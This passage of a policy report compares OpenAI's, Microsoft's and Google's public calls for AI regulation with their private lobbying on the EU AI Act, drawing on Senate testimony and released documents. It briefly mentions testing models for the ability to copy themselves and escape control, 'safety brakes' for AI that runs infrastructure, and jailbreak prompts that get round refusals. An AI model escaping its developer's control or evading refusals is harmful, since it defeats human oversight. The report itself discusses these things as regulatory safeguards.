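# The gap between frontier AI firms' public calls for regulation and their private lobbying

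## What did the draft EU AI Act regulate, and how does private lobbying become known?

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked US senators for a government agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke those licences. Five weeks later, Perrigo (2023) reported in the Time magazine article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that OpenAI had privately asked EU officials to narrow the duties that the planned EU AI Act would place on the company. Judging whether the two requests conflict requires knowing what the Act would have required, and from whom. It also requires knowing what companies ask for in private, and the public record of those requests has large gaps.

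### The Act as first proposed

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the first draft in April 2021. That draft, *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, divides uses of AI into tiers according to the harm they could do.

The top tier contains uses that the Commission wanted to ban. These include "social scoring" of citizens by public authorities, systems that manipulate people subliminally in ways likely to harm them, and live biometric identification by police in public places, such as face recognition, with exceptions for cases like the search for a missing child. The bottom tier contains uses that the draft leaves almost free of duties. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary of the proposal, puts the vast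 majority of AI systems in this tier and gives video games and spam filters as examples. A few transparency rules apply across the tiers, requiring that people know when they are dealing with a machine and that realistic AI-made images, audio and video carry a disclosure.

Most of the argument has been about the middle tier, high-risk systems. A system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside inspection, as in robot-assisted surgery, or if its use is listed in an annex to the draft. The annex covers eight areas of life, and the listed uses include scoring exams, screening job applicants and judging the reliability of evidence in a police investigation. The Commission could later add uses within these areas without a new law.

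High-risk systems are legal, but whoever wants to sell one has to do a good deal of work first. Under the draft, the seller must:

- run a risk management process for the whole life of the system, covering its intended use and any misuse that the seller could reasonably foresee;
- train and test the system on data that are "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete";
- write technical documentation before the sale, and build in automatic logs of what the system does;
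- give customers instructions that state the system's accuracy and its known risks;
- design the system so that a person can oversee it, overrule it and stop it;
- carry out a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets all these requirements, and enter the system in a public EU database.

For most uses in the annex, the seller would do the conformity assessment itself, and only remote biometric identification would require an outside assessor. The Commission's reason was that the field was young and expertise in auditing AI was only starting to develop. A substantial change to the system would require a new assessment, which is a burden for a company that keeps altering its product after release.

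### Providers, deployers and tools with no fixed purpose

Most of these duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. Organisations that use the system in their work have lighter duties. The 2021 draft uses the term "user" for these organisations, while later versions use "deployer", which is clearer because it excludes people using a chatbot privately at home. If a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants, the company is the provider and an employer that uses the program is the deployer.

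The draft makes high-risk status depend on a system's "intended purpose", defined as the use the provider has in mind, as set out in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Commission borrowed this approach from product safety law, which covers products such as lifts and toys. It works well for products with a single use.

GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT, has no purpose in this sense. A customer can have it write a poem, summarise a contract or rank job applicants. Engineers and lawmakers came to call such systems general-purpose AI, and the 44 definitions in the 2021 draft do not include one for them. A recruitment tool built on GPT-3 also adds a party to the chain. OpenAI makes the model, a software company turns it into a product for ranking applicants, and an employer uses the product.

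The high-risk duties are hard to assign to either company in that chain. The software company chose the sensitive use, but it would have to vouch for training data that it has never seen and cannot change. Only OpenAI knows how the model was made, but the duties presuppose a purpose. The draft requires data that represent the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and tests against measures that suit the intended purpose. A company that does not know whether its model will be used in a classroom or a police station cannot meet either requirement precisely. If lawmakers still class the model as high-risk because some customer might put it to a high-risk use, its maker must meet the full set of duties for the poem as well.

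So the drafting problem would have existed without any lobbying. A great deal of money also depended on how it was solved, because each solution moved costs from one set of companies to another.

### From proposal to law

Only the Commission can propose EU laws of this kind. Its draft goes to the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments. The two have equal power over the law, and each prepares its own amended version. In the Parliament, a committee handles most of the work, led by the member who steers the bill, called the rapporteur. In the Council, national officials negotiate over a series of redrafts, largely out of public view. In November 2021, the Council circulated one such redraft of the AI Act, with reworked definitions of "provider" and "user" (Council of the EU, 2021). It was marked "LIMITE", which keeps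 a document from general circulation.

Once the Parliament and the Council have settled their positions, their negotiators meet with the Commission behind closed doors, in what is called the trilogue, to agree on a single text. Both the Parliament and the Council must then approve that text. The trilogue's secrecy tends to favour lobbyists with money and contacts, according to *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, a February 2023 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels.

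A lobbyist can therefore ask for the same change in several places, and timing matters. OpenAI's paper reached Commission and Council officials in September 2022, before either the Parliament or the Council had fixed its version. The Parliament passed its version on 14 June 2023, six days before the Time article. That version was the Parliament's opening position for the trilogue, and the Act became law only in 2024. Perrigo calls it the "final text", but also notes that a last round of negotiations was still to come.

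### Where the evidence comes from

Private lobbying here means requests that a firm makes to officials in meetings, papers or draft texts and does not publish at the time, so someone else has to make them public.

The best evidence of lobbying on the AI Act comes from freedom-of-information requests. EU rules let people ask an institution for documents it holds, and Time used them to get OpenAI's paper and the Commission's notes of its meetings with the company. Such a paper is strong evidence because it contains the firm's own wording. Meeting notes are weaker because an official has condensed an hour's talk into a few sentences. If no one wrote up a phone call, there are no notes to request. The method is also slow. The public could read OpenAI's paper nine months after officials did, by which time the Parliament had voted. The method covers less in the United States, where the Freedom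 of Information Act applies to federal agencies but not to Congress.

Academic researchers have the same problem. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, a 2023 paper, compares members' speeches with the position papers of interest groups. It covers companies only through their associations because, it explains, individual companies' papers are difficult to obtain.

The EU also runs a transparency register, in which lobbyists enter their clients or interests, their finances and the laws they are trying to influence. It had more than 12,000 entries at the end of 2022. Alongside it, commissioners and directors-general, the Commission's most senior civil servants, publish logs of their meetings with lobbyists. The European Court of Auditors, which examined the system in an April 2024 audit, found the information useful but full of gaps:

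- Lobbyists need to register before they meet a commissioner, a commissioner's personal staff or a director-general. They need not register to meet anyone lower down, and the people who draft the articles of a law usually sit lower down.
- Emails, chance encounters and one-to-one phone calls do not count as meetings.
- The Council did not require even its senior staff to publish their meetings with lobbyists.
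- The register rests on an agreement between the institutions and not on a law, so nobody can fine a lobbyist who breaks the rules. The main penalty is removal. From 2019 to 2022 the register lost an average of 990 entries a year after quality checks or missed updates, but only six removals followed a complaint and an investigation.

Since November 2023, the Parliament has required all its members to publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists. Previously, only committee chairs, rapporteurs and their counterparts from other parties had to do so. The change came five months after the Parliament voted on the AI Act. Even a complete log would show only who met whom and on what subject, not what the lobbyists asked for.

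American disclosure is stricter in form, because it rests on a statute with penalties. The U.S. Code's *Reports by registered lobbyists* requires lobbyists to file quarterly reports listing the issues they worked on (with bill numbers where practicable), the chambers of Congress and federal agencies they contacted, the names of the lobbyists, and the money involved, rounded to the nearest $10,000. Lobbyists do not have to disclose what position they took.

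That omission matters a lot for anyone comparing public and private statements. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a page in a database of these filings, lists bills such as the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act and the CREATE AI Act, but doesn't show whether OpenAI wanted any of them to pass. The sums don't reveal a company's position either, because the form would look the same whether the company argued for strict safety standards or against them. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, against OpenAI's $1 million. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the next quarter, on subjects that included export controls, cybersecurity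 and AI safety standards.

Congress could require lobbyists to disclose more. Montana makes them report whether they sought to support, oppose or modify a measure, and Colorado has a similar rule, according to *Other States Show Whether Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026), a summary by Reinvent Albany, which backs the same change in New York.

The federal reports also miss some lobbying. A person who spends less than 20 per cent of their working time for a client on lobbying, measured over three months, does not count as a lobbyist. A chief executive can easily spend a week in Washington meeting senators and stay below that threshold, so the reports need not name him. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, checks a sample of reports every year. Its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) examined 101 reports and estimated that filers could document their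 income or spending in 94 per cent of cases. The reported dollar figures are therefore probably sound. But the law does not require GAO to look for lobbyists who never registered, or to check whether the reports cover all the lobbying that took place.

The remaining sources are leaks and officials who talk to reporters anonymously. A leaked draft bill can show the exact clauses a company wanted, but it may be an early version that the company later dropped, and the leaker had a motive. Anonymous officials can add details missing from the official records. Perrigo quotes a Commission source, not authorised to speak publicly, who recalled that OpenAI's staff never set out what good regulation would look like at their first meeting in Brussels in June 2022. The official notes include OpenAI's worries but don't mention this omission. However, readers can't check such a recollection, and officials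 defending their own draft are not neutral.

The evidence is therefore most plentiful where an institution keeps files, has to release them and has received a request from a journalist or campaigner. In practice, that means the Commission in 2022 and 2023. A firm that rarely appears in the released documents may have lobbied less, or it may have lobbied by phone rather than in writing.

### Lobbying and capture

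Critics of the AI companies often speak of regulatory capture, which Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?*, describe as industry co-opting a regulatory regime so that private welfare comes before public welfare. They also call industry participation an important part of the policy process, and the European Court of Auditors, despite its complaints about the register, calls lobbying an essential tool in democratic societies. Officials who write rules for a technology need to hear from the people who build it, and OpenAI told Time that it wrote its 2022 paper at the request of EU policymakers. Asking for a change in a bill is lawful and is not by itself evidence of capture, even when the change would save the company money. To establish capture, a critic has to show that the industry's pressure changed the rule and that the change harmed the public.

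## What did OpenAI, Microsoft and Google tell the US Congress in 2023?

In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft asked Congress for a new agency to license the most capable AI models, so that companies would need government permission before training or releasing them. Google wanted existing regulators to oversee AI instead. All three companies welcomed regulation in general terms, which committed them to very little. Their specific requests are more informative because they concern which models a rule would cover, what it would require, who would enforce it and what the penalties would be.

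The best record of what OpenAI and Microsoft told Congress is their sworn testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican.

### OpenAI: licences above a threshold

Altman testified on 16 May 2023, alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry. In a cautious opening statement, he suggested that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for models above a threshold of capabilities, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

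Altman was firmer under questioning. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether tools like OpenAI's should need a licence, Altman replied that the company had been calling for this. He also agreed that the agency should be able to take a licence away, which Graham pointed out could put a company out of business.

Senator John Kennedy then asked each witness which two or three rules they would impose if they were king or queen for a day. Altman first proposed the licensing agency. He also wanted safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as tests of whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control. Finally, he wanted independent experts to audit whether a model met those standards, so that the company and the agency would not be the only judges.

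Senator Jon Ossoff noted that any law would have to define what it covered. Altman answered that the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, although the figure would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which he thought harder to define but more accurate. Pressed for examples, he suggested models that can manipulate a person's behaviour or beliefs, and models that could help create novel biological agents.

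It's unclear whether GPT-4, OpenAI's latest model at the time, would have needed a licence. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for the approach to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do), not for what models could do in 2023. On that account, OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4 without a licence. But earlier in the hearing he had named the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade as one of his greatest concerns, and manipulation was one of his examples of a threshold. The ambiguity matters because a licensing rule wouldn't burden a company until it had a model above the threshold.

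Altman supported lighter rules for AI already on sale. He liked Blumenthal's idea of independent laboratories that would publish scorecards on AI models, similar to nutrition labels. He said people should know when they are talking to an AI and when an image is AI-generated, and he thought a national privacy law would be good. He opposed a six-month pause in training more powerful models, which Marcus and thousands of others had called for in an open letter. He thought tests and audits were better than a "calendar-clock pause".

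Altman also wanted to spare smaller developers. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the dangers of creating an agency, Altman said it could slow American companies so much that China overtook them, or impose burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders. Start-ups, independent researchers and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify, would work under a different framework. He did not propose exempting them entirely, because a smaller model can still cause great harm.

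Altman proposed no penalty beyond the loss of a licence. Hawley suggested a federal right for anyone harmed by AI to sue the company that made it. Altman first asked whether people couldn't already sue, then said that clearer laws on the technology and consumer protection would "definitely" be a good thing. Earlier, he had told Senator Dick Durbin that he didn't yet know what the right liability rules were.

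At the hearing, Montgomery praised the EU AI Act for regulating AI according to its use, which was also IBM's advice to Congress. Altman did not bring up the Act, but later that month he said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with it. When he next appeared before Congress, in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow American AI (Fortune, 2025).

### Microsoft: licences for models and data centres

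Nine days after Altman's testimony, Microsoft published its plan in *Governing AI* (2023), by Brad Smith, its vice chair and president. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft thought existing law was probably enough for most uses of AI, but not for foundation models, the large models on which developers build many other products. Microsoft wanted a new agency to oversee foundation models, and licences for the most capable ones and for the data centres that train and run them.

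Smith testified before Blumenthal's subcommittee on 12 September. By then, Blumenthal and Hawley had drawn up a framework for a law, with licences for high-risk AI development, an independent oversight body, transparency rules and legal liability for AI companies. In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023), Smith endorsed the framework and went into much more detail than Altman had. He called for different rules for applications, models and data centres.

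For applications such as ChatGPT, Smith mainly wanted agencies and courts to enforce existing laws. For example, a bank may not discriminate by race when it grants mortgages, even if it uses AI to assess applicants.

He saw no need for new legislation on most models either, such as those that only translate text. The exception was frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability. Their developers would need a licence, which might require them to:

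- have internal and external experts test a model extensively before release;
- notify the government before large training runs;
- assess the model for dangerous capabilities;
- share important safety information with the regulator, possibly including the results of monitoring after release.

Smith set no threshold for a frontier model, but he said the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House in July 2023 applied to models more capable than those already released, such as GPT-4. A licensing law with the same definition would also have left out the models on sale at the time.

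Smith proposed that operators of data centres for advanced AI should need a separate licence, with requirements for cybersecurity and physical security. He combined this with duties he called "KY3C", modelled on the rules that make banks check their customers' identities to prevent money laundering. Data-centre operators would have to know who was using highly capable models, at least for sensitive purposes. Model developers would have to run their models on licensed infrastructure. Organisations using AI would have to label AI-generated images, audio and video, at least where there was a significant risk of harm. Microsoft sells cloud computing, so the infrastructure rule would have bound the company, but it would also have steered developers towards cloud businesses that could get a licence.

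Smith's other main proposal was "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. He compared them to the brakes that stop a lift from falling if its cables fail. Regulators would decide which systems needed brakes, developers would add a way to detect unintended behaviour and shut the system off, and operators would test it regularly. These systems would run only in licensed data centres. Smith admitted that few AI systems had this much control over infrastructure in 2023, but wanted Congress to write the rules before such systems became common.

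Smith told the senators that licensing was "indispensable" in some high-risk situations but could not deal with every problem. In the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), he compares an AI licence to a driving licence, in that a developer without one could not make its model available. The new agency would not replace existing ones. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for instance, would still approve medicines and would have to learn to assess the AI involved.

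That programme is fairly demanding, but Smith hedged much of it. He said several of the customer checks "might be appropriate", and he thought the effect of licensing on open-source models needed more discussion. His written testimony proposed no fines, but he supported replacing Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, with rules better suited to AI.

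### Google: existing regulators

No one from Google testified at either hearing. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, took part in the Senate's first AI Insight Forum the day after Smith's testimony, according to Miller's *Transcript* (2023), published by Tech Policy Press. The forum was closed, so there is no public transcript to compare with those of Altman and Smith. Hawley drew the contrast when he thanked Smith for answering questions in public, as others in the industry were about to gather the next day.

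Google's papers are a better guide to what it wanted. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, announced the main one, *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, on 19 May 2023 in a post called *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress*. The paper groups its advice under opportunity, responsibility and security. It recommends that governments "direct sectoral regulators to update existing oversight and enforcement regimes" to cover AI, as quoted in Search Engine Journal. A sectoral regulator oversees one part of the economy, as the FDA does for medicines.

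Google was more explicit in a June comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that had asked for views on how to hold AI developers accountable. The NTIA received more than 1,400 comments. According to the Washington Examiner article *A 'Department of AI'?*, the leading companies agreed that regulation was important but disagreed about which agency should be in charge.

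Google proposed what Walker called a "hub-and-spoke model". The hub, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has no regulatory powers and would give other agencies technical guidance. Those agencies, the spokes, would regulate AI in their own fields. Walker argued that this would suit AI's many uses better than a single regulator, according to OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI*, which drew on a Washington Post story. Google also supported measures aimed at high-risk AI, according to Search Engine Journal's summary. It accepted that audits and certification could help show that a system was trustworthy, but warned that they were difficult to carry out because so many things affect a system's risks.

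Google preferred existing regulators to a new agency. That position is not necessarily weak, since many sectoral regulators already have staff, legal powers and penalties. But general-purpose models belong to no sector. A hospital regulator could examine a diagnostic tool built on such a model, but it is hard to see which existing agency would have checked the model itself before release. Altman and Smith both wanted a new agency to do that check.

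This disagreement is barely visible in the three companies' general statements. In an undated paper on regulation, Google quoted Pichai's view that AI is too important not to regulate, which Altman or Smith could also have said.

| | OpenAI | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| General welcome | Government intervention is "critical" as models grow more powerful | The risks are too important for self-regulation alone | AI is too important not to regulate |
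| What the rules would cover | Models above a threshold of capability or computing power | Frontier models, advanced AI data centres and AI that controls critical infrastructure | High-risk uses, sector by sector |
| Main duties | Safety tests before release and independent audits | Tests before release, notice of large training runs, safety brakes, customer checks | Updated versions of existing sector rules |
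| Enforcer | A new agency | A new agency alongside existing ones | Existing agencies, with guidance from NIST |
| Penalty | Loss of the licence | No release without a licence | Whatever existing agencies can impose |

### How senators and sceptics reacted

Many of the senators were pleased, and some were surprised. Durbin called the May hearing historic and said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Graham thought an agency with licensing powers was the simplest and most effective answer, and Welch said Congress absolutely had to have one. The law firm Pillsbury counted Graham, Welch, Durbin and Cory Booker among the supporters of a federal AI agency.

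Other senators doubted that an agency would work. Hirono couldn't picture a licensing scheme for a technology with so many uses, and pointed out that a rule on labelling AI images didn't require one. Hawley preferred lawsuits because, he said, agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they oversee. Blumenthal told the witnesses that "you guys will run circles around" a new agency if it didn't have enough money and scientists.

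Marcus also supported an agency, but warned that regulatory capture could produce rules that change little and that only large companies can afford to follow. He told the senators that Big Tech's preferred plan amounted to "Trust us". But he also said that Altman's sincerity about the dangers was obvious to someone sitting next to him.

At the end of the May hearing, Blumenthal said that many industries tell Congress they favour rules, "but not those rules", and then object to every rule on offer. He judged that the witnesses were genuinely willing to be regulated. His remarks came closest to asking whether the firms' lobbying matched their public statements, a question that arose soon afterwards when EU documents were released. No senator asked Altman what OpenAI was requesting in Brussels.

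At the September hearing, Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, argued that audits, assessments and certifications were necessary but only "half measures", which companies could turn into box-ticking. He wanted legal duties on how companies design AI systems, and bans on some uses, such as emotion recognition and predictive policing. Smith agreed in his opening remarks that this was no time for half measures, although much of the licensing scheme he had proposed consisted of tests and assessments. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, was much less worried than Smith about frontier models. He called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence "science fiction" and said that no company or country controlled a chokepoint in AI development, but he accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors might need stricter licensing.

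Outside Congress, free-market groups attacked the licensing idea. Americans for Prosperity responded to Altman's testimony with *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*, arguing that the cost of compliance would hinder competition and help China catch up. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sided with Google in its own comment to the NTIA, which objected to treating new AI tools as "guilty until proven innocent", according to *Google comes out against a 'Department of A.I.'*, on the institute's website. The Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, complained in *Senate hearing with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman focuses on generative chatbots* that lawmakers had thought more about AI's risks than its benefits. It had written to the subcommittee's members that week to point out how AI was already helping people.

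On the day Altman testified, Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping AI rules. In September, Blumenthal still hoped for legislation by the end of the year, but Kennedy thought the Senate was not nearly ready to write a good bill and expected "baby steps". Congress passed no licensing law in 2023.

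## What did the three firms ask EU officials to change?

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all asked EU officials not to apply the high-risk duties to general-purpose AI merely because a customer might use it for a high-risk purpose. They wanted those duties to fall on whoever chose that purpose, such as a company that turns GPT-3 into a tool for screening job applicants. OpenAI also asked for three narrower changes. Its requests are the easiest to check because Time published the company's paper in full. The record on Microsoft and Google is less complete, and some of their requests were public from the start.

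### The proposals they were responding to

Minutes of Council meetings obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory show that the Commission saw no need to define general-purpose AI in its 2021 draft because the Act regulated only high-risk use. Some national governments disagreed. In May 2022 France, which then chaired the Council's negotiations, proposed new articles covering general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems", according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022).

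France proposed that developers of these systems meet only some of the high-risk duties and check their own compliance. They would also have had to cooperate with the companies that built products on their systems, which the French Presidency of the Council (2022) justified as a fair sharing of responsibilities. The high-risk rules refer to a system's intended purpose, which these systems lack, so the Council later settled on a legal fiction. Under the clause, which Muller quotes in a statement to the German parliament, the developer should read "intended purpose" as the system's possible high-risk use.

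France also proposed exempting developers that explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused".

In the Parliament, the Greens and the Left wanted to go much further. They proposed that any system with undetermined uses should count as high-risk, which would have put the full set of duties on GPT-3. The firms faced a moderate proposal in the Council and a strict one in the Parliament, and some of their objections fit the strict one better.

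### OpenAI's white paper

OpenAI sent officials its seven-page *White Paper on the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* in September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT. In it, OpenAI welcomed the Act, agreed that AI needed oversight from outside the industry, and commented on four parts of the drafts.

The most important request concerned GPT-3. OpenAI argued that the model was not high-risk "by itself", although customers could use it in high-risk ways, and worried that the drafts would cover all its general-purpose systems by default. It thought it already qualified for France's exemption but feared that the clause on misuse would take the exemption away. This objection was reasonable, because the clause would have penalised companies for studying how people might abuse their models. Such research will always turn up reasons to expect abuse, and a company that did none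 could say it had no such reasons.

OpenAI proposed replacing the clause with a set of conditions. A developer would be exempt if it excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, periodically assessed how people might misuse the system, and took reasonable measures against the risks it found. These conditions were easy to meet, because OpenAI did not suggest that anyone other than the developer should check the assessments or decide which measures were reasonable. A developer could also keep its exemption while knowing that some customers were breaking its rules.

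OpenAI backed the request by describing its own precautions. It gave extra scrutiny to "high stakes applications" in fields such as law, medicine and finance. It would not support a customer who used GPT-3 to determine whether someone was eligible for a job, but it might support one who used it to suggest text for job adverts. Customers reached GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), a connection to OpenAI's own servers, so OpenAI could enforce these rules by reviewing who signed up and blocking repeated abuse.

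The second request was to drop an amendment on AI output that could pass for human work. In April 2022, a draft report for the European Parliament (2022) by Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, the members steering the bill, proposed adding systems to the high-risk list if they generated text that "would falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic", or audio and video that misrepresented real people. OpenAI objected that this could make GPT-3 and its image generator, DALL·E, high-risk however customers used them, since both could in theory produce such content. It suggested relying on the Act's existing transparency rules, which EU lawmakers could amend if necessary. Those rules could require developers, for instance, to watermark their output or keep a way to confirm that their system had made it.

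OpenAI was right that the amendment was very broad. Language models are meant to produce text that reads as if a person wrote it, and most such text is harmless. But the Commission's draft required disclosure of realistic AI-made images, audio and video, not text, so without a change a customer could still have published GPT-3's writing as a person's. OpenAI answered that it already required customers not to mislead people about AI-generated content, and that it believed its systems' output did not mislead anyone. It offered no evidence for that belief beyond its own policies and tools.

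OpenAI also wanted to update its systems for safety without triggering a new conformity assessment. The draft required one after any "substantial modification", meaning a change that affected the system's compliance or altered its intended purpose. OpenAI changed its systems constantly in response to how people used them, and new assessments could delay those updates. It gave the example of hate speech filters, which need quick updates because hate speech takes new forms as new social movements arise.

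OpenAI's proposed exception would cover changes made for safety that the developer did not reasonably expect to harm anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights. If the developer later had reason to think a change had caused such harm, it would have to undo the change and carry out a new assessment before trying again. Under the 2021 draft, companies would have done most of these assessments themselves, although Perrigo describes the exception as a way to avoid a potentially lengthy assessment by EU officials. The proposal's weakness is that the developer would also decide whether an update counted as a safety measure. A stricter hate speech filter, for example, might start blocking people who describe the abuse they have suffered. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that the assessment rules might not apply to it as a supplier of general-purpose systems. It was more concerned about products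 that it or its customers might build for high-risk uses.

The last request, from OpenAI, was to focus the high-risk list on uses with a material effect on someone's job or education. The draft covered AI for "recruitment or selection", including advertising vacancies, and AI for assessing students. OpenAI pointed out that this could include a customer's tool that used GPT-3 to help people write job descriptions, or one that helped teachers write exam questions. In both cases a person would review and finalise the text, and OpenAI saw large benefits and little risk.

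OpenAI's replacement wording was fairly modest. It kept screening applications, evaluating candidates, promotion, dismissal and marking exams on the high-risk list. It removed the reference to advertising vacancies but added systems that determine access to them, which could still cover a system that decides who sees a job advert. OpenAI also changed systems intended "to be used for" recruitment to systems intended "to make decisions" about it, which could have mattered more than its examples suggest. The seller of a tool that ranks applicants might then argue that it only advises the recruiter, who makes the decision. OpenAI said that a system should count as high-risk if people relied on it as a primary input, but left this out of its proposed text.

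OpenAI also wanted the EU to be able to add new uses to the high-risk list quickly, since it expected more to emerge. It welcomed a proposal from the Czech Republic, which had taken over the Council presidency from France in July 2022, to let the Commission remove uses from the list.

### OpenAI's meetings with the Commission

Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, according to records Perrigo obtained. OpenAI wanted the Commission to clarify its risk framework and asked how it could help. It was already concerned that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk and that more systems would be classified that way by default.

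According to Perrigo's anonymous Commission source, officials came away from the June meeting thinking that OpenAI, like the larger technology companies, feared that overregulation would hurt innovation. OpenAI's employees said they knew about the risks and were doing all they could to reduce them, but they did not explicitly ask for lighter rules. The source complained that OpenAI never described good regulation. That may well be true of the June meeting, but in September the company gave officials replacement wording for several clauses.

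On 31 March 2023, OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to the Commission. An employee stressed the importance of "learning by operating", or releasing a model and adjusting it based on how people used it. OpenAI's request on safety updates would have protected this practice. The company also told officials it could adjust a model's instructions so that it refused, for example, to explain how to make dangerous substances. Perrigo points out that users could sometimes get round such refusals with carefully worded prompts, known as jailbreaks. He quotes no request from this meeting to change the Act.

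### Microsoft and Google

Much of the evidence on Microsoft and Google comes from *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, in which the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory accuses the companies of a "covert defanging" of the Act. The group obtained valuable documents, but it mostly quotes them in fragments and sometimes reads more into them than the quotations support. Google did not respond to the group's request for comment, and Microsoft said it could not accommodate the request.

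Microsoft set out its main argument publicly in *A Balancing Act*, a September 2021 blog post about its comments on the Commission's draft. The post uses the example of a restaurant that buys a text analytics service. The restaurant might use it to scan customer reviews for praise, which carries little risk, or to scan CVs for key words, which could affect applicants' fundamental rights. Microsoft concluded that accountability should lie with those closest to the people affected, because suppliers often cannot see what customers do with their services. It wanted the Act to recognise a separate "deployer" role and to assign monitoring after release to those closest to a system's use.

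Microsoft also accepted that suppliers had responsibilities, including testing, transparency and governance procedures. It took a harder line a year later, after France's proposal. In an open letter to the Czech Presidency, which Corporate Europe Observatory quotes, Microsoft saw "no need" for a specific section on general-purpose AI and argued that a company could not comply with any of the high-risk requirements without knowing the tool's purpose. That goes too far, because a developer can document how it built a model, keep logs and test for common failures without knowing every use. Microsoft's own post had called for suppliers to do some of this.

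Corporate Europe Observatory's private documents on Microsoft show less than its commentary suggests. Days after the Commission published its draft of the Act in April 2021, Microsoft emailed to ask for a meeting about the "right balance" in regulation and Europe's position compared with the United States and China. A note of a July 2021 meeting with Roberto Viola, who headed the Commission department in charge of the Act, says they discussed the Act's possible impact on start-ups and small businesses. The Observatory presents this as Microsoft arguing that the Act would harm them. That's plausible, but the sentence it quotes gives only the topic, not what Microsoft said about it.

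Google also made part of its case in public. In April 2022 Marian Croak, a Google vice president, told a Google-sponsored conference in Brussels, which Benifei attended, that the Act needed to distinguish better between the responsibilities of users, deployers and providers. Corporate Europe Observatory takes her to mean that only companies that adapt a general-purpose model to a specific task should have to comply. Her quoted remark is vaguer, but a paper that Google sent to the Commission on 11 July 2022 supports this reading. In it, Google argued that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that their developers would find the rules on data, human oversight and transparency difficult or impossible to meet in practice.

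Google also told the Commission that France's proposal "completely shifts the burden" to developers of general-purpose AI. That was an exaggeration, since France wanted these developers to help companies further down the supply chain comply, not to take over all their duties. Minutes of another exchange show that the Commission told Google about the exemption for developers that rule out high-risk uses. The Observatory says Google was concerned about this exemption but doesn't quote the reason.

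Google was still making the same request during the final negotiations. By October 2023, negotiators were considering common rules for all foundation models, with further duties for "very capable" ones and for general-purpose systems "at scale", meaning those with very many users. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), a response that Corporate Europe Observatory published and attributes to Google, the company asked negotiators to reject the tier for systems at scale and to regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications. For the most advanced models, it wanted the Commission to draw up a code of practice with industry and AI experts.

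Google objected to thresholds based on computing power. It argued that two models might use the same amount in training, but one developer might have checked its data for bias and tested the model continuously while the other did neither. It added that developers were finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. Google also argued that user numbers were no better as a basis for thresholds, because a model with few users could do great harm if those users made decisions in a critical sector.

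These are good points about thresholds, but Google's alternative would have postponed the problem. Google preferred tests of what a model can do, which it compared to crash tests for cars, but it acknowledged that such tests were not yet well established. It wanted voluntary codes or similar forums to work out which models to cover and what their developers should do. It also opposed a general requirement for outside experts to probe models for flaws (red-teaming), citing trade secrets, security and a shortage of qualified testers. That makes the comparison with cars awkward, because carmakers in Europe must pass officially supervised crash tests before they can sell a new model.

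### Trade associations and the US government

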